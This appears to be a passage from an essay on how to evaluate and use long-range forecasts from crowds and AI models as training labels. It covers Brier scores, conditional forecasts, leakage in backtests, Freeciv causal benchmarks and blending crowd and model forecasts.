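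A Brier score can worsen over longer horizons even if forecasters are just as skilled. More countries change over 25 years than over five, which increases p(1 − p), the part of the score that no skill can remove, where p is the share of questions that resolve as Yes. On the nuclear questions, 1 of 42 resolved as Yes within five years and 5 of 42 within 25. Someone who knew those frequencies in advance and used them as the probability for every country would have scored about 0.08 worse at 25 years than at five. The forecasters' scores worsened by roughly half as much, so they still had some ability to tell which countries were more likely to change 25 years ahead.

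That is encouraging for crowd labels, but the evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they worked quickly. They gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all forecasts were zero. The five nuclear questions that resolved as Yes involved only India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose things that change slowly, which should make them easier to forecast than most events 25 years away.

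The test provides no evidence about models because no model took part. A current model can't be given the same test fairly because its training data includes the fact that Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Crowd forecasts of distant events can also depend heavily on wording. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report on when AI might match people at most work, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that different framings of the same question can move experts' estimates by ten to fifteen years. At least one framing must therefore produce a bad label. Sarma and colleagues also find that the field has no resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration, and that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions.

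### If A happens, will B?

A government can't tell from a 20% forecast whether its policy would change the chance of the event. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as "How likely is B if A happens?" But such a question never resolves if A doesn't happen. Of 1,000 questions whose conditions each have a 1.5% chance, about 985 would never produce an outcome label.

Conditional forecasts can also be mistaken for estimates of what a decision would cause. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example about a US law to pause the training of the most advanced AI systems. Claude Opus 5 forecast a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion if the law passed and an 8% chance if it didn't. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. Its explanation for the gap was that Congress would probably pass the law only after some major shock, and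 that the shock, rather than the law, would make a disaster more likely.

A law with no effect could produce the same two numbers. Suppose a shock has a 2% chance of happening. If it happens, the law has a 60% chance of passing and a disaster has a 75% chance. Without a shock, the law has a 0.3% chance of passing and a disaster has a 7% chance. The probability of a disaster is then 62% if the law passes and 8% if it doesn't.

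The causal question is what would happen if someone passed the law without anything else changing first. It can never resolve fully, because we see the world either with the law or without it, but not both. Even a perfectly accurate crowd forecast for the conditional question would be a very poor label for the causal one.

FutureSearch's solution is to have its system imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision. It limits the method to decisions that a specific person will make soon and can't easily reverse, and that person has to supply the background. These limits are sensible, because a donor's choice about one grant is unlikely to be evidence of a great shock. But FutureSearch sells these forecasts, and we can't tell from the track record it cites whether the causal ones are right. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) suggested to Alexander that forecasters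 could instead forecast many combinations of conditions, changing only one at a time. He knew of no study of how well that works.

There is little evidence on whether models or people forecast conditional questions better. In FRI's test, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and they seemed to misunderstand what they were being asked. The test is more than a year old, and Alexander reports it without figures. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought models were still worse than top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how models compared with an average smart person. FRI was working on a new benchmark to measure this, but it doesn't appear to have published the results.

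### Testing models on past questions

Backtesting avoids the wait, but it only works if the model doesn't know the answers. Researchers have tried telling the model to ignore them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. Some questions resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest resolved after the latest.

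The models did much better on the older questions. Instructing them to use only what was known before January 2023 removed 48% of that advantage overall, but only a third on politics and geopolitics. Asking the models to write out their reasoning didn't eliminate the advantage either. About 98% of the explanations they wrote under the instruction showed no sign of later knowledge, but the forecasts still benefited from it.

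The older questions might have been easier, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could have seen in training, so DeepSeek's lead of 0.068 on the late-2024 questions probably came from memory. That lead is more than three times the one superforecasters had over GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench in 2025.

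*FutureSim* (2026) uses a stricter method. It replays the news from January to March 2026 to AI agents without live web search, adding each day's articles only when the simulated date reaches that day. This prevents leaks through search, but the model's training data must still end before the replay begins. The longest forecast this method can test is therefore about as long as the time since the training data ended. A fair test of ten-year forecasts would need a model whose training data ended at least ten years ago.

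Developers could train such a model from scratch on old text. Alexander describes removing all modern knowledge from an AI as the dream experiment. But there is much less digital text from before, say, 2000, so the model might forecast worse than current ones for reasons unrelated to long-range questions.

### Checking for consistency

Researchers can check whether a set of forecasts is consistent without waiting for any outcome. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for combining a constant annual risk f over T years:

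1 − (1 − f)^T

Someone who thinks nuclear war has a 1% chance every year should give it a 63.4% chance over a century. If they also say 1% for the century, they have made a mistake. But being consistent doesn't mean that 1% a year is right. A forecaster who says 0.1% a year and 10% a century is also consistent, and so is one who says 2% a year and 87% a century.

A good forecaster can fail this check. Suppose the evidence can't settle whether the annual risk is 0.1% or 1.9%, and both are equally likely. The right forecast is 1% for the first year and 47% for the century, rather than the 63.4% the formula gives. The formula doesn't apply because each peaceful year is evidence that the risk is the lower one. Safer checks use only rules that hold in every case, such as that an event can't be less likely within ten years than within five.

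Conditional forecasts must satisfy one of those rules:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A)

In the pause law example, this makes the overall chance of a disaster about 8.8%. If Claude had put the chance of a disaster after the law passed at 10% instead of 62%, the overall chance would have been 8.0%. The check can hardly distinguish those two forecasts because the law is so unlikely to pass. The check is weakest for questions with rare conditions, which are also the least likely to resolve.

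### Replaying a simulated world

A computer game avoids several of these problems. Researchers can save a Freeciv game, then continue it with and without one change to see what difference the change makes. Lee, Merrill and Karger also suggest replaying the same position many times with different random events, which would give something close to p, the best available probability. With 1,000 replays, the estimate's standard error would be at most 1.6 percentage points.

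The first trials either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models forecast the altered game better with information about the change than without it, but their forecasts could still be poor. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on its ordinary forecasts and 0.360 on its forecasts after the switch to a republic, which is worse than always answering 50%.

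Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test with eleven newer models and eleven kinds of change. They measured how well each model predicted the size of the effects:

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. Suppose a change adds 10 cities and a model predicts 25. The model has the right direction but scores −0.5, which is worse than if it had predicted no effect.

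All eleven models scored below zero in the main setting, from a low of −0.65 to a high of −0.08 for Claude Opus 5, although ten of them predicted the direction of effects better than chance. Most reacted about as strongly to placebo changes, which should have made almost no difference, as to real ones. GLM-5.3, which made the best ordinary forecasts of quantities, came second on the size of effects but only eighth on their direction. A model's skill at ordinary forecasts is therefore an unreliable guide to its skill at causal ones.

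The models may have done poorly largely because they didn't know the game well enough. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own but 0.13 with extra tools and a manual of the game's rules and typical patterns. Nobody has a manual like that for the effects of real laws, so the score without it is probably the better guide to the real world.

Neither benchmark shows whether people would do better. Lee, Merrill and Karger tried their questions on ten people who were not selected for skill and who made ordinary forecasts, not causal ones. Their average forecast did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, whereas real governments learn and change their strategies. Alexander thinks the difference in difficulty between ordinary and causal questions may be similar in the game and in the real world, but that is a guess.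 FRI could at least find out who is better inside the game by giving superforecasters the same altered positions.

### Choosing a supervisor without a track record

When neither the model nor the crowd has a record on a type of question, a claim about which is stronger is a forecast. Suppose a developer estimates from the model's short-range results that it will lead by 0.002 in Brier score on questions about the 2050s, with a standard deviation of 0.01. There is then about a 58% chance that the model is stronger and the crowd would be giving it weak supervision, and a 42% chance that the crowd is stronger and training on its forecasts would be ordinary teaching. The developer can't use performance gap recovered (PGR) to find out which is true, because calculating it requires scores on questions that haven't resolved.

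A disagreement between the crowd and the model doesn't show which is more accurate either. If the crowd's forecast is 35% and the model's is 15%, the model may have accounted for something the crowd missed, or it may have extrapolated a trend too far.

The developer can still choose a sensible label by blending the two forecasts. When they disagree widely, a small expected lead for the model is a poor reason to ignore the crowd. For example, if they typically differ by 20 points and the developer expects the model to lead by 0.002, the formula for the best blend gives the crowd 47.5% of the weight.

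Developers would also be wise to record the model's forecasts before training it on the crowd's. Training teaches the model to agree with the crowd, so its agreement afterwards is no longer independent evidence that the crowd was right. Researchers could then score both sets of forecasts as the questions resolve, and a developer in the 2050s would have the long-range record that nobody has now.
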